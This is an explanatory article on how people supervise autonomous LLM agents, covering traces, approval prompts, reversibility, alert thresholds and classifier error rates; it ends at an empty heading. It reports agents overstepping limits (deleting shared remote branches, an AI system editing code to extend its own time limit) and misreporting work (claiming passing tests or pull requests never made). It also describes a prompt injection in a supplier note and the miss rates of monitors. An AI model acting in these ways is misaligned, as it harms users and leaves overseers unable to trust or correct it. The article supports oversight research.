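# Human Supervision of Autonomous LLM Agents: Monitoring, Alerts and Intervention

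## What does it mean to supervise an agent?

An LLM agent is a large language model that pursues a goal over many steps by calling tools. It runs commands, edits files, fills in web forms, sends messages and, if it has access to an account, spends money. Supervising an agent means watching what it does, with the power to correct or stop it. The supervisor is often the user who set the task. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi note that agents ask their own users for approval as they work, which makes using a system harder to distinguish from overseeing it.

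Agents need supervision because they use tools. An agent may delete a file by mistake before anyone reads about it, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer has no effect until someone acts on it.

### The agent loop

A language model by itself only produces text. It becomes an agent when a program around it carries out some of that text as commands. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes the cycle behind Codex, the company's coding agent, which could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn. The program first sends the model a prompt containing the user's request. The model returns either a message for the user, which ends the cycle, or a request for a tool call, for instance to list the files in a folder. The program runs the call, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again.

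Each tool call is one action. The model requests the action and the program executes it, so a person or another program can hold the action back before it takes effect. An early mistake carries forward into later steps because every result goes into the next prompt.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* includes an example adapted from the company's internal log of agent misbehaviour. Software teams keep their code in a shared repository, usually managed with Git, and each separate line of work in it is called a branch. Local branches are on a developer's own machine, while remote branches are on a server the whole team shares. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the remote branches, wrote a pattern to select some of them, and issued a command to delete those. The user may have meant only the local branches.

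A user who read only the agent's closing message would have learned of the deletion after it happened. Checking only the final output can also miss errors, because the output can look fine when the work behind it is wrong. Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 primer from the research institute Data & Society, describe a test in a computational biology laboratory where an agent produced an answer that the lead researcher called "numerically right but methodologically wrong". The agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off, by averaging each fly's speed and then averaging across the group. Instead, it used one fly's data to stand in for all of them. By chance that fly moved at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted tolerance and would have passed.

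Passi and Singh trace such failures to a "goal-plan-execution gap". An agent can go wrong when it turns a goal into a plan or when it turns the plan into actions. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that people must assess agents while they run, because reviewing output misses errors and no test before release can cover every possible sequence of actions. The fly case supports only part of this conclusion, because the laboratory found the fault by reading the record after the run, before any harm had been done. Live supervision is worth the effort when actions have lasting effects, as in the branch case.

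### Before, during and after the run

A supervisor can exert control before the run by setting permissions and budgets, giving instructions and reviewing the agent's plan. An account without the right to delete remote branches would have prevented the deletion however the agent interpreted the request. Such a limit works only if the agent cannot change it. When Sakana AI tested its AI Scientist, a system for automating research, some experiments ran over their time limit, and the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit. Plan review protects less than a permission does, because agents revise their plans as they go, and a plan that reads "remove stale branches" is as ambiguous as the original request. Mitchell and colleagues report that developers in one interview study nonetheless treated the plan as a reliable guide to what the agent would do. More detailed instructions can reduce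 ambiguity, but users who specify too much in advance end up doing the work they meant to delegate.

During the run, the supervisor may have to approve actions one by one, through prompts that hold each action until the supervisor allows or refuses it. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, by default asks before it runs commands or changes files, and users accept 93% of these prompts. Anthropic also describes approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The high acceptance rate alone does not show carelessness, since an attentive user would also accept most of what a competent agent proposes.

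The alternative is live monitoring, in which the agent proceeds without waiting while the supervisor watches, ready to interrupt. Claude Code users can interrupt at any point, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. In the branch case, the supervisor would have to notice the remote branches in the list and stop the agent before it ran the next command. Many systems mix the two. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents that normally run freely and stop for a person only on particular risk signals, such as an irreversible operation or low confidence.

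Review after the run relies on the trace, the record of the agent's plan, reasoning, actions and results. By then a reviewer can't prevent the deletion, but can find it in the trace, try to undo it and tighten the permissions for next time.

### In the loop and on the loop

People often say that all of these arrangements have a "human in the loop". According to Mitchell and colleagues, the phrase merges three traditions: in aviation the human prevents unintended harm, in autonomous weapons the human authorises consequential acts, and in machine learning the human supplies feedback for training. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) proposes a clearer definition based on cause and effect. Under this definition, a human is in the loop if the process cannot produce its result without that person's contribution, and on the loop if the process produces its result by default but the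 person can prevent, change or override it.

A supervisor is in the loop if an agent's action, such as a deletion, cannot proceed without their approval. They are at most on the loop if the action would go ahead while they were away. An approval prompt that approves itself after thirty seconds of silence therefore puts the supervisor on the loop, even though it looks like a request for permission. The same person can be both in one run, approving every deletion but only watching file edits. Baum and Laux also count later review and limits set in advance as being on the loop, since both correct the process without being a step in it.

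Being in the loop is the stronger safeguard in one respect, because nothing happens if the human is absent. But that benefit disappears if the human clicks "allow" without paying attention. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) goes as far as to say that an approval gate people pass routinely provides no oversight at all. The human's position therefore determines only who has to act for harm to occur, not whether the human will notice anything.

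### Four requirements

Passi and Singh set out four requirements for effective oversight. The supervisor must know enough about what the system can do and how it fails, see enough of its actions, and have meaningful control over its behaviour, such as the ability to restrict tools or forbid a course of action. Fourth, the supervisor must be able to pause, redirect, roll back or shut down the agent before errors compound. Intervention depends on the other three requirements, since the ability to pause an agent is of little use to a supervisor who cannot tell when to do so.

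In the branch case, the loss of any one is enough to let the deletion through:

- Without knowledge, the supervisor reads the whole command and does not realise that it applies to the team's server.
- Without observation, an expert with every power to stop the agent never sees the command, or sees it too deep in a log to notice. Five cooperating agents in one study exchanged 90 messages, 7,230 words in all, to answer a single question about the birthplaces of US presidents.
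- Without control, the supervisor sees and understands what is coming, but the agent has full access to the server and the interface offers no way to hold or restrict it.
- Without timely intervention, the supervisor works all of this out an hour later.

The argument is mostly conceptual. Its fieldwork comes largely from one laboratory, whose team examined runs afterwards rather than watching them continuously. The requirements are also less absolute than the list suggests. A supervisor who knows little about Git could refuse every command that deletes anything, which would save the branches but also block many harmless deletions. Still, the scheme explains a common weakness in products. Passi and Singh find that builders mostly supply means of intervention, and sometimes control, because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what the agent has done.

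Faas and colleagues also require that supervisors know enough about the system and can affect it, but they add that supervisors must be able to stay attentive and have a motive to do the task well. These additions matter for long runs. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983 how operators lose skill and awareness as automation improves. Laws such as the EU's AI Act require effective human oversight of high-risk systems, but a legal requirement alone does not keep supervisors attentive.

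### Where dangerous actions come from

Anthropic's engineers list four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. The agent may be overeager and, while working towards the user's goal, take a step the user would not approve, such as using a password it found. It may make an honest mistake about what an action will affect, for instance by treating a shared branch as its own. An outsider may have planted instructions in a file, web page or tool result that the agent reads, an attack called prompt injection. Or the model may be misaligned, meaning that it pursues a goal of its own.

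Any of the four could lead an agent to propose the same command to delete the remote branches. A supervisor who sees only that command can often tell that it is dangerous, but seldom why the agent proposed it.

How much a supervisor needs to know beyond the action itself depends on the cause of the problem. The supervisor can detect overeager help by comparing the action with the request. For example, "clean up old branches" does not clearly authorise deleting shared work. Anthropic warns that these cases are still hard to catch because the action looks like reasonable problem-solving. To spot an honest mistake, the supervisor has to know the fact that the agent got wrong, such as who owns the branch, because a supervisor with the same false belief will approve the action.

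Planted instructions are sometimes easier to suspect. If an agent fixing a display bug sends the contents of a password file to an unfamiliar address, the task can't plausibly explain it. But data leaving the system does not prove an attack. Anthropic's log also includes an agent that prepared to post a script to an outside website only to get help with debugging. Misalignment is the hardest of the four to see in a single action, since each step can look harmless. The agent's written reasoning or a pattern over many steps might reveal it.

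The supervisor can block the action without knowing its cause, and blocking is Anthropic's defence in all four cases. The cause still matters afterwards, because blocking one deletion may be enough to correct a misunderstanding but leaves a planted instruction in the agent's prompt.

### Reversible and irreversible actions

Whether the branch deletion is irreversible, as Anthropic calls it, depends on the branch. A Git branch is a name for the latest in a chain of saved changes, called commits. Deleting the branch removes the name but leaves the commits, as Git-Mastery's *Lessons* demonstrates, so someone who can still find the right commit can put the name back. Git keeps a log on a developer's own machine that helps with this, but Pearce (2006), in *Enable reflogs by default in any repository with a working directory*, left shared server repositories out of that default. The hosting service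 GitHub offers a restore button for the branch behind a closed pull request, which is a proposal to merge a branch into the main code, according to GitHub's *Deleting and restoring branches in a pull request*. Failing that, Atlassian's *How to restore a deleted branch* suggests a colleague's local copy, a backup of the server or the log on a local machine. One delete command could therefore remove ten branches, of which nine can be restored with a click and one cannot be recovered.

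*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) replaces the division into reversible and irreversible actions with five classes. The examples here apply these classes to the branch case where possible.

| Class | Criterion | Example |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Listing the branches |
| R1, restorable | The agent can restore the earlier state exactly | Deleting a private branch after saving a full copy, with permission to put it back |
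| R2, compensable | A further step reaches an acceptable equivalent at a known, limited cost | Cancelling an order for a fixed fee |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs another person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Deleting a branch that only a colleague's laptop still holds |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall or make good the effect | Deleting the last copy, or sending a confidential file to a stranger |

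Restoring the earlier state exactly after a change requires a complete record of that state, existing authority to write it back without anyone's help, and no outsider having seen or acted on the change. In Waghmare and Sufi's draft catalogue of 536 tools that agents can call, 333 have no effect and 203 change something. Of those 203, 115 are classed as irreversible. The ratings are rough, since when one of the two researchers reviewed 148 of them with AI assistance, the review matched the catalogue on only 75.

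*Revisable by Design* (2026) gives a more mathematical definition, in which an action *a* is reversible if some inverse action *a*⁻¹, carried out after it, returns the world to its state before *a*. It also separates the agent's state from the state of the world. For example, erasing the deletion from the agent's conversation history does not restore the branch.

Undoing an agent's action can go wrong in any shared workspace, because other people keep working after the action. Waghmare and Sufi tested this in Git. An agent saved a commit and a contributor added another on top. The standard command for undoing the last commit then removed the contributor's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place. In their file tests, restoring the saved original erased a colleague's later edits in all eight cases. A more careful procedure, which compared the versions, kept the colleague's work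 every time, but left the conflict unresolved where both edits touched the same line. The tests were small and used scenarios chosen to probe weak points, so they do not measure how often undo fails in practice. They do support Waghmare and Sufi's view that having an undo command is not a sufficient reason to let an agent act alone.

How soon a supervisor must act depends on whether the agent's action can be undone. If someone has saved copies of the branches and nobody has built on the change, a review the next morning may be soon enough. If a command would delete the only copy, the supervisor has to act before it runs. An agent that asks only after an irreversible action gives its supervisor "notification rather than control" (*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, 2026).

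## What can the supervisor see while the agent works?

A supervisor can stop an irreversible action only if they see it before it runs. They see a trace of the run, and the interface's developers decide how much it includes and in what form.

### The parts of a trace

Magentic-UI, an open-source research prototype from Microsoft (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025), browses the web, runs code and handles files while its user watches. It shows the user most of what commercial agents show. Suppose the user asks how much a family that visits the Seattle Aquarium four times a year would save with annual passes. The agent first drafts a plan, which the user can edit and must accept before the run begins. The screen then shows text updates on one side and the agent's browser on the other.

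| Part | What the supervisor sees in Magentic-UI | What produces it |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | A list of steps in plain sentences, with a progress bar | The agent, with the user's edits |
| Reasoning and action text | A description of each action, often with a reason | The agent |
| Step summaries | A banner for each plan step, which folds away the actions once the step is complete | The agent |
| Screenshots | Pictures of the browser, linked to the matching text | The surrounding program |
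| Live view | The browser itself, which the supervisor can take over | The surrounding program |
| Final answer | A closing message and any files | The agent |

Most of what the supervisor reads is therefore the agent's description of its own work. The screenshots and the live view come from outside the agent but take longer to check.

Magentic-UI also has an action guard, which holds some actions for approval. Its developers label each kind of action in advance as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file always brings up an approval prompt and scrolling never does. Clicking a button might be harmless or place an order, so a second language model decides whether the click needs approval.

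### Detail that overwhelms and summaries that hide errors

A complete trace soon grows longer than most people will read. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, analysed 5,851 coding sessions by real developers and found a median of 59 tool calls per session. Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026), in *HANSEL*, labelled 1,177 steps from 96 web tasks by hand and judged that only a quarter mattered for checking the answer. The rest were page loads, scrolling, abandoned searches and failed attempts. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026) cites an earlier finding that long reasoning traces can make users perform worse and misjudge how well they did.

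A summary is quicker to read, but it may leave out the detail that contains the error. For example, "Checked the ticket prices" could describe an agent that looked up the price of a child's ticket or one that guessed it.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies at Microsoft, each with twelve employees of a large technology company. Both problems appeared in the first study, where participants ran three tasks at once in Magentic-UI, with its standard trace and all its controls. Excluding runs that hit technical problems or ran out of time, the final result was wrong for one of nine pizza orders, five of ten recipe lists and ten of twelve aquarium calculations.

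In six of the aquarium runs, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer. In the failed pizza order, the participant read that three items had gone into the cart and believed it, although the browser showed two. Another participant said, "I'm just gonna trust it," after seeing that the agent had left the official website.

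These figures are for the person and the agent together, so they don't show what share of errors people miss. Small errors could get through because several participants examined the trace only if the final answer looked wrong, and an estimated ticket price looks much like a real one. Participants also found the text repetitive and hard to return to after working on something else.

### Redesigning the trace

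For the second study, the researchers made three kinds of summary by hand and asked twelve participants, eight of them from the first study, to judge finished answers:

- **Flowchart:** the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows.
- **Citation:** a short written account, with links from its phrases to marked-up screenshots.
- **Specification:** a checklist of requirements that the answer must meet, plus the assumptions the agent made, such as that a museum member will not bring guests.

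Participants gave an acceptable verdict on 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the citation summary and 65% with the specification. Each design was tested on different tasks, so the ranking is only suggestive. Participants also took longest with the specification, at about 525 seconds per answer compared with 390 for each of the other designs.

The flowchart may have done badly because a sequence of sensible steps can look reasonable even if the agent made a mistake in one of them. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the process looked reasonable. But participants who had only a checklist, which left out the process, lost track of how the agent had reached its answer and went back to the full trace more often.

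The final interface therefore linked the specification to the full trace. Clicking a requirement scrolled to the relevant text and highlighted the evidence in the screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, using the standard trace for four and the new interface for the other four.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report the results as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results, with a correction for small samples. They count 0.2 as a small effect, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. A negative value means the figure was lower with the new interface. Participants who correctly rejected a wrong answer, for example, took 271 seconds on average with the standard trace and 230 with the new interface. Dividing the difference of −41 seconds by a spread of about 62 gives −0.67, or −0.65 after the correction.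 Across all answers, participants were only 12 seconds faster on average with the new interface (−0.29).

Accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, an effect size of 0.18, which is too small to count as meaningful. The published averages imply that participants rejected 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface, so the gain came from two correct answers that they wrongly rejected only with the standard trace.

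Among participants who accepted a wrong answer, the new interface raised average confidence from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale, an effect size of 0.85. This matters because a supervisor who doubts an answer may check it again. The checklist may have been partly responsible. The researchers filled it in from the agent's trace, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met received a green tick.

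With so few participants, these estimates are rough. The 95% interval for the −0.65 estimate includes zero, and the interval for 0.85 begins at about zero. However, Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern with a different design. Their system, HANSEL, reopens the web pages the agent relied on, with the same filters and searches applied, so that the user can check the answer on the page. Fourteen participants reached correct answers in 130 seconds on average, compared with 168 with an ordinary interface, and felt more confident. Accuracy was 82% compared with 75%, a difference that could be due to chance. When the agent was wrong, participants using HANSEL still failed to submit the right answer about a third of the time. Better presentation has so far made checking faster, but neither study establishes that it helps users catch more errors.

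### What developers do instead of watching

In these experiments, checking was the participants' whole job. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, asked 17 experienced developers what they do at work, in interviews held in July and August 2025. The developers described four forms of oversight:

- setting limits and standing instructions before giving the agent a task
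- working out a plan with the agent
- monitoring it in real time
- reviewing its output afterwards

The developers rarely monitored the agent in real time, and most never deliberately looked at its reasoning. When they did notice trouble during a run, they often relied on a rough cue, such as an unusually long running time. The researchers suggest that developers could skip live monitoring because they had already split their work into small tasks that finished quickly. This may not hold for longer tasks. The sample is also narrow, since 12 of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

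Reviewing the output was far more common, but developers took shortcuts. One was to rely on the plan instead of checking what the agent had done. But in the coding sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, agents abandoned 28% of their stated steps on average. Abandoning a step isn't necessarily a mistake, and developers were no more likely to change the code later when the agent had strayed further from its plan.

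Developers also took passing tests as a guarantee that code was correct. But in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) built 500 substitutions that changed the documented behaviour of software while every existing test still passed. In one illustrative example, a program switched from scoring answers by exact match to scoring them by similarity of meaning. The researchers designed these changes to escape the tests, so the number doesn't measure how often agents make such changes. *Looks Fine to Me*, covered in a later section, tests how people respond to code with hidden flaws.

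Other developers skimmed the output and the agent's explanations for anything odd. Some trusted the agent when the work was beyond their expertise, including one who shipped a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier. One developer gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed, although two agents can make the same mistake.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these habits as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, since nobody can follow everything a fast agent does. That is a fair defence of shortcuts in general, but a weaker one for shortcuts that depend on the agent's own description of its work.

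### Why the agent's own account is weak evidence

The agent's closing report is the account a supervisor is most likely to read. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared 5,115 such reports with the log of tool calls, which the program running the agent records independently. On average, a report mentioned 9% of the actions. A useful report has to leave most actions out, but these reports were also biased. The further an agent had departed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of the log.

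Agents sometimes reported work that their logs did not show. One reported "All tests pass" when it had only searched the test files and never run a test. Another reported creating a pull request, but its log contained no such action. It is unclear how common this is. The researchers used a language model to check claims against logs, but it often disagreed with a human coder, and they drew no conclusions from its count.

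The supervisor can read the reasoning text that the model writes on the way to a decision, but this text may omit things that influenced the decision. Researchers can test for omissions by planting a hint in a question, such as "the answer is C", and checking whether the model changes its answer. If it does, the hint had an effect, even if the reasoning doesn't mention it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Both are older models, so the percentages may not apply to current ones.

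*Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes cases without planted hints in which the reasoning also left out important parts of the decision. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026), which covers nine open-weight models, finds that a model's answer is often fixed before the text reaches it, though the remaining steps still read like deliberation. The supervisor may also not see the full reasoning. Only 11.5% of the sessions in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's data contained separate reasoning text, and its median length was 40 characters, which suggests that these were summaries.

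*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), however, cites research in which reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it to perform the task. An agent that must write down intermediate results to solve a hard problem is less able to leave them out. The reasoning is therefore worth reading, but it gives the supervisor better grounds for suspicion than for reassurance. If the agent cleaning up branches writes that they seem to belong to the whole team and that it will delete them anyway, the supervisor should stop it. But if it writes that it has confirmed nobody uses them, the supervisor needs to see the check it ran. Anthropic goes further, and its automated reviewer does not read the agent's reasoning at all.

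### Evidence the agent did not write

An interface could link each of the agent's claims to the action in the tool-call log that supports it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich propose marking any claimed outcome that no logged action verifies. For example, "All tests pass" would link to a test run or carry a warning that the log contains none.

A log can also help find decisions the agent made without the user's knowledge, such as deleting saved data while tidying up after a session. Sun and colleagues wrote a program that sorts the recorded evidence into separate behaviours and links each to its source, without using a language model. Eight models acting as monitors were better at identifying such decisions and locating the evidence in most settings when they had the program's output. It is uncertain whether the output helps people as much, because the work with human review consists of five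 example cases.

Even an accurate log records only what the agent did. In the aquarium task, the agent often assumed that the family lived outside Washington State because claiming the resident price meant ticking a box. The log would show the price the agent read, but not the box it left unticked. For this reason, participants in the Microsoft studies valued the list of assumptions, and some still wanted a search engine to look for what the agent had missed.

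The order of the evidence matters too. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send an auditor only the summary totals. Instructions planted in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The request looks harmless because the user has approved the auditor and allowed the agent to send files. It is forbidden only because the agent put the raw rows in the file several steps earlier.

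The researchers tested whether people refuse such requests more often when the prompt states the combined effect. They assigned 80 volunteers to four interfaces, 20 to each. Every volunteer made twelve decisions, six on requests that broke the user's restriction and six on legitimate ones, for a total of 960 decisions. Some of the unsafe requests were clearly wrong on their own, while others were wrong only because of earlier steps.

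| Interface | What it shows | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact action | The precise arguments as well, such as file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Chronological log | Also the user's original restriction and all recorded events in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
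| Consequence ledger | The same facts as the log, joined into a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

In the invoice case, the ledger records that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that sending it would transfer those rows to the auditor. The ledger doesn't mark this as a violation, so the reviewer still has to compare the transfer with the restriction.

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Unsafe approvals were 22.5 percentage points lower with the log than with the conventional prompt, and a further 8.3 points lower with the ledger. After adjusting for differences between participants and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimate that unsafe approvals were 7.9 points lower with the ledger than with the log, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. The statement of consequences probably helps, but the interval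 is also consistent with no effect.

The result is similar for requests that were unsafe only because of earlier steps. People approved 22 of 80 with the ledger and 29 of 80 with the log. When the violation depended on a connection across several steps, they approved 7 of 30 with each. A single sentence may be too short to explain a long chain of steps.

The fuller interfaces also had drawbacks. With the ledger, people refused about 14% of legitimate requests, compared with 8% with the conventional prompt, and took twice as long to decide. Half of the requests were unsafe, far more than in ordinary work. A supervisor who sees one unsafe request in a thousand may read the ledger less carefully.

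The ledger's reliability also depends on the record behind it. Its monitor never reads the agent's account of what it did. When the agent writes a file, the monitor notes every source that went into it, so a file made from raw invoice rows is still linked to them whatever it is called. In a separate test, the monitor flagged 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and reported too little evidence to judge the other six. It raised five false alarms on 120 harmless actions. When the researchers withheld part of the record, it caught 64% of the violations that depended on earlier steps, down from 86%.

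The volunteers saw only correct statements of consequences. Hossain and colleagues say the next study should include wrong or incomplete ones, to test whether reviewers catch them.

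## When should an alert interrupt the supervisor?

An alert is any signal that draws the supervisor's attention to a particular action or state. It may pause the action, as an approval prompt does, or only notify the supervisor while the agent continues. Even a clear alert of either kind takes time to read, and a supervisor can read only so many carefully, so a system needs a way to decide which actions justify an interruption.

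### What can raise an alert

The simplest trigger is a fixed rule. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that agents always seek approval before deleting files, sending emails or making purchases, because these actions are irreversible, but generally not before reading files or searching the web. It also recommends more scrutiny for actions that affect other people, cost a lot or are new in that setting. Fixed rules are predictable, but they take little account of context, such as whether an agent is uploading code to the team's private repository, which is routine, or to a public one, which would leak it.

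A risk score can take context into account. A program, often a second language model, estimates how dangerous each action is, and the system raises an alert if the estimate passes a threshold. Claude Code combines this kind of scoring with fixed rules. According to Anthropic's current *permission modes* documentation, the tool first applies the user's own rules, then allows most read-only actions and most edits inside the working folder. It sends nearly everything else to a classifier, a model that decides whether to block the action.

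Some problems show up only over several actions. One failed command means little, but an agent that fails the same way ten times is probably stuck. The agent can also interrupt the supervisor by asking a question.

An alert does not correct an error by itself. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs. In 31% of them, something flagged a deviation, but no response removed the error. The sample contains only failures, so it excludes any runs that succeeded because of an alert.

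A system can also refuse an action without asking anyone. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) sorts each action into execute, ask or refuse. Refusing takes none of the supervisor's attention, which matters if the supervisor is unlikely to catch the danger even if asked.

### Misses and false alarms

Signal detection theory describes how to judge any alarm that works from uncertain evidence. Suppose a system scores every action for risk from 0 to 100. Harmful actions tend to score higher, but the scores overlap, because deleting a folder of temporary files looks much like deleting a folder of work. Each action then has one of four outcomes:

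| | Score above the threshold | Score below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful action | Hit | Miss |
| Harmless action | False alarm | Correct pass |

Lowering the alert threshold catches more harmful actions but also causes more false alarms, and raising it does the opposite. To reduce both misses and false alarms, the developer needs scores that better separate harmful from harmless actions. If a user complains of too many prompts, the detector may be poor or the threshold may be too low, and raising the threshold fixes only the second problem.

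In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) measured the tradeoff between false alarms and missed dangerous actions on 125 coding-agent actions. Many were deliberately hard to judge, such as disguised delete commands and harmless commands that looked alarming. Fixed rules scored the clear cases and a language model scored the rest. The system flagged 26% of the safe actions at a threshold of 35 and 88% at a threshold of 10. To catch every dangerous action, it had to flag nearly every safe one. False alarm rates should be lower in ordinary work, which contains fewer borderline cases.

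People may also disagree about what counts as a false alarm. Turan had a language model label the same 125 actions while playing three kinds of reviewer. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 of them safe, while the cautious one called only 45 safe. Real reviewers could plausibly disagree in the same way, because the simulated ones disagreed mostly about how much risk to accept. An alert threshold therefore has to reflect how badly errors and interruptions would affect the people involved.

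### How likely must harm be?

Suppose an action has probability *p* of causing a harm with loss *L*. Interrupting the supervisor causes a loss *C*, and the supervisor stops a fraction *s* of the harms that an alert flags.

- Without an alert, the expected loss is *pL*.
- With an alert, the expected loss is *C* + *p*(1 − *s*)*L*: the interruption, plus the harms that the supervisor lets through.

The alert is worthwhile if *C* + *p*(1 − *s*)*L* is less than *pL*, which simplifies to:

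*p* > *C* / (*sL*)

Suppose an interruption takes one minute and the harm would take 600 minutes (ten hours) to repair. If the supervisor stops 90% of flagged harms (*s* = 0.9), the threshold for interrupting is a 1/(0.9 × 600) chance of harm, which is about 0.19%, or one in 540. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which people caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands. With *s* = 0.136, the threshold rises to about 1.2%, or one in 82.

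A supervisor who misses more should receive fewer alerts, because each one prevents less harm. Actions below the alert threshold can still cause harm, however. An action with a 1% chance of harm has an expected loss of six minutes. Asking the weaker supervisor about it would take one minute and save only about 0.8 minutes on average. It would make more sense to refuse the action, improve the supervisor's catch rate or make the damage easier to repair.

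Making damage easier to repair lowers *L*, which sharply raises the threshold for an alert. In the branch-deletion case, if restoring the branches would take ten minutes, an alert to the better supervisor is worthwhile only above an 11% chance of harm. If one click would restore them, a one-minute interruption is never worthwhile. If the agent could destroy 1,000 hours of work, the threshold falls to about one chance in 54,000, so in practice the agent should always ask. This supports asking about severe irreversible actions but not about every irreversible one, since most emails do no damage even though they can't be recalled.

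DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive the same rule for the special case where the person never errs (*s* = 1). *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) traces the idea to interfaces that predate LLM agents and compared the expected value of acting, asking the user and doing nothing.

The formula also assumes that the supervisor never spoils good work. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) drops that assumption. In its model, a junior agent can hand the whole task to a senior one, which may fail where the junior would have succeeded. If the senior succeeds 90% of the time and the costs are as above, a junior that has reached the end of its work should hand the task over only if its own chance of failure exceeds about 10%.

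An approval prompt falls between these cases, because supervisors refuse some harmless actions. In the ledger experiment described earlier, people refused between 8% and 14% of legitimate requests, depending on the interface. If the better supervisor refuses one harmless action in ten, and each refusal wastes ten minutes, the threshold rises from 0.19% to 0.37%.

The value of *s* may also fall as alerts multiply. In Anthropic's test it fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts, which would raise the threshold from 1.0% to 3.3%. Turan simulated a reviewer who catches every dangerous action for the first 25 alerts, and whose catch rate then drops by two percentage points with each further alert, to a minimum of 20%. When the system sent this reviewer every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When it sent only the riskiest 64% of actions, 42% of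 the dangerous ones got through, including those the reviewer never saw.

The simulation's result depends on the decline that Turan assumed, so it shows that extra alerts could make an agent less safe, but not how many alerts it would take. A team could estimate *s* for its own supervisors by planting known errors in the agent's work and counting how many they catch, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest. The team would have to run this test at the normal volume of alerts, because a fresh supervisor may catch many more errors.

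### Why most alerts can be false

If harmful actions are rare, most alerts can be false even when the false alarm rate is low. Anthropic's published figures for the classifier in Claude Code show how. Every action that reaches the classifier first goes through a fast filter, which gives a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. If the filter flags the action, the same model examines it again and reasons before deciding. The fast filter flags 8.5% of harmless actions and misses 6.6% of harmful ones. Together, the two stages flag 0.4% of harmless actions and miss 17% of harmful ones.

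Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful:

| | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms among 9,990 harmless actions | about 849 | about 40 |
| Harmful actions flagged, out of 10 | 9.3 | 8.3 |
| Harmful actions missed, out of 10 | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| Share of alerts that are real | about 1% | about 17% |

If each flag went to a person, a supervisor would review about 92 alerts to find one real danger with the fast filter alone, and about six with both stages. The slower check removes 95% of the false alarms but results in one more missed harm per 10,000 actions.

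The threshold formula can show whether that exchange is worthwhile. The slower check clears about 810 of the filter's alerts, and about one of them is a real harm, so the average chance of harm per cleared alert is roughly 0.13%. That is below the better supervisor's 0.19% threshold for a ten-hour harm, so these alerts would not justify interrupting a person unless the typical harm exceeded about 14 hours.

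The results depend heavily on the assumed base rate of 10 harmful actions in 10,000. If the rate were 1 in 10,000, only 2% of the alerts from both stages would be real, compared with 68% at 100 in 10,000.

The error rates are uncertain too, and they come from different datasets. Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, but misses on only 52 actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. The 17% miss rate is based on about nine misses, which is consistent with a true rate from about 9% to 30%. The 52 actions include only those that an employee refused or someone flagged later, so any that nobody noticed are missing. The figures also describe an early version of the classifier, which Anthropic has since strengthened.

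The same arithmetic applies to any review in stages. *Jev-LiteMAS* (2026) calculates the share of items that a first check passes on for closer review as π*r* + (1 − π)*f*, where π is the share of items that are bad, *r* is the share of bad items the check catches and *f* is the share of good items it flags. In the example, the slower second check runs on 8.6% of actions. Because it runs only on actions the first check flags, the miss rate of the whole system can't fall below the first check's 6.6%, however accurate the second check is.

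### Counting repeated blocks

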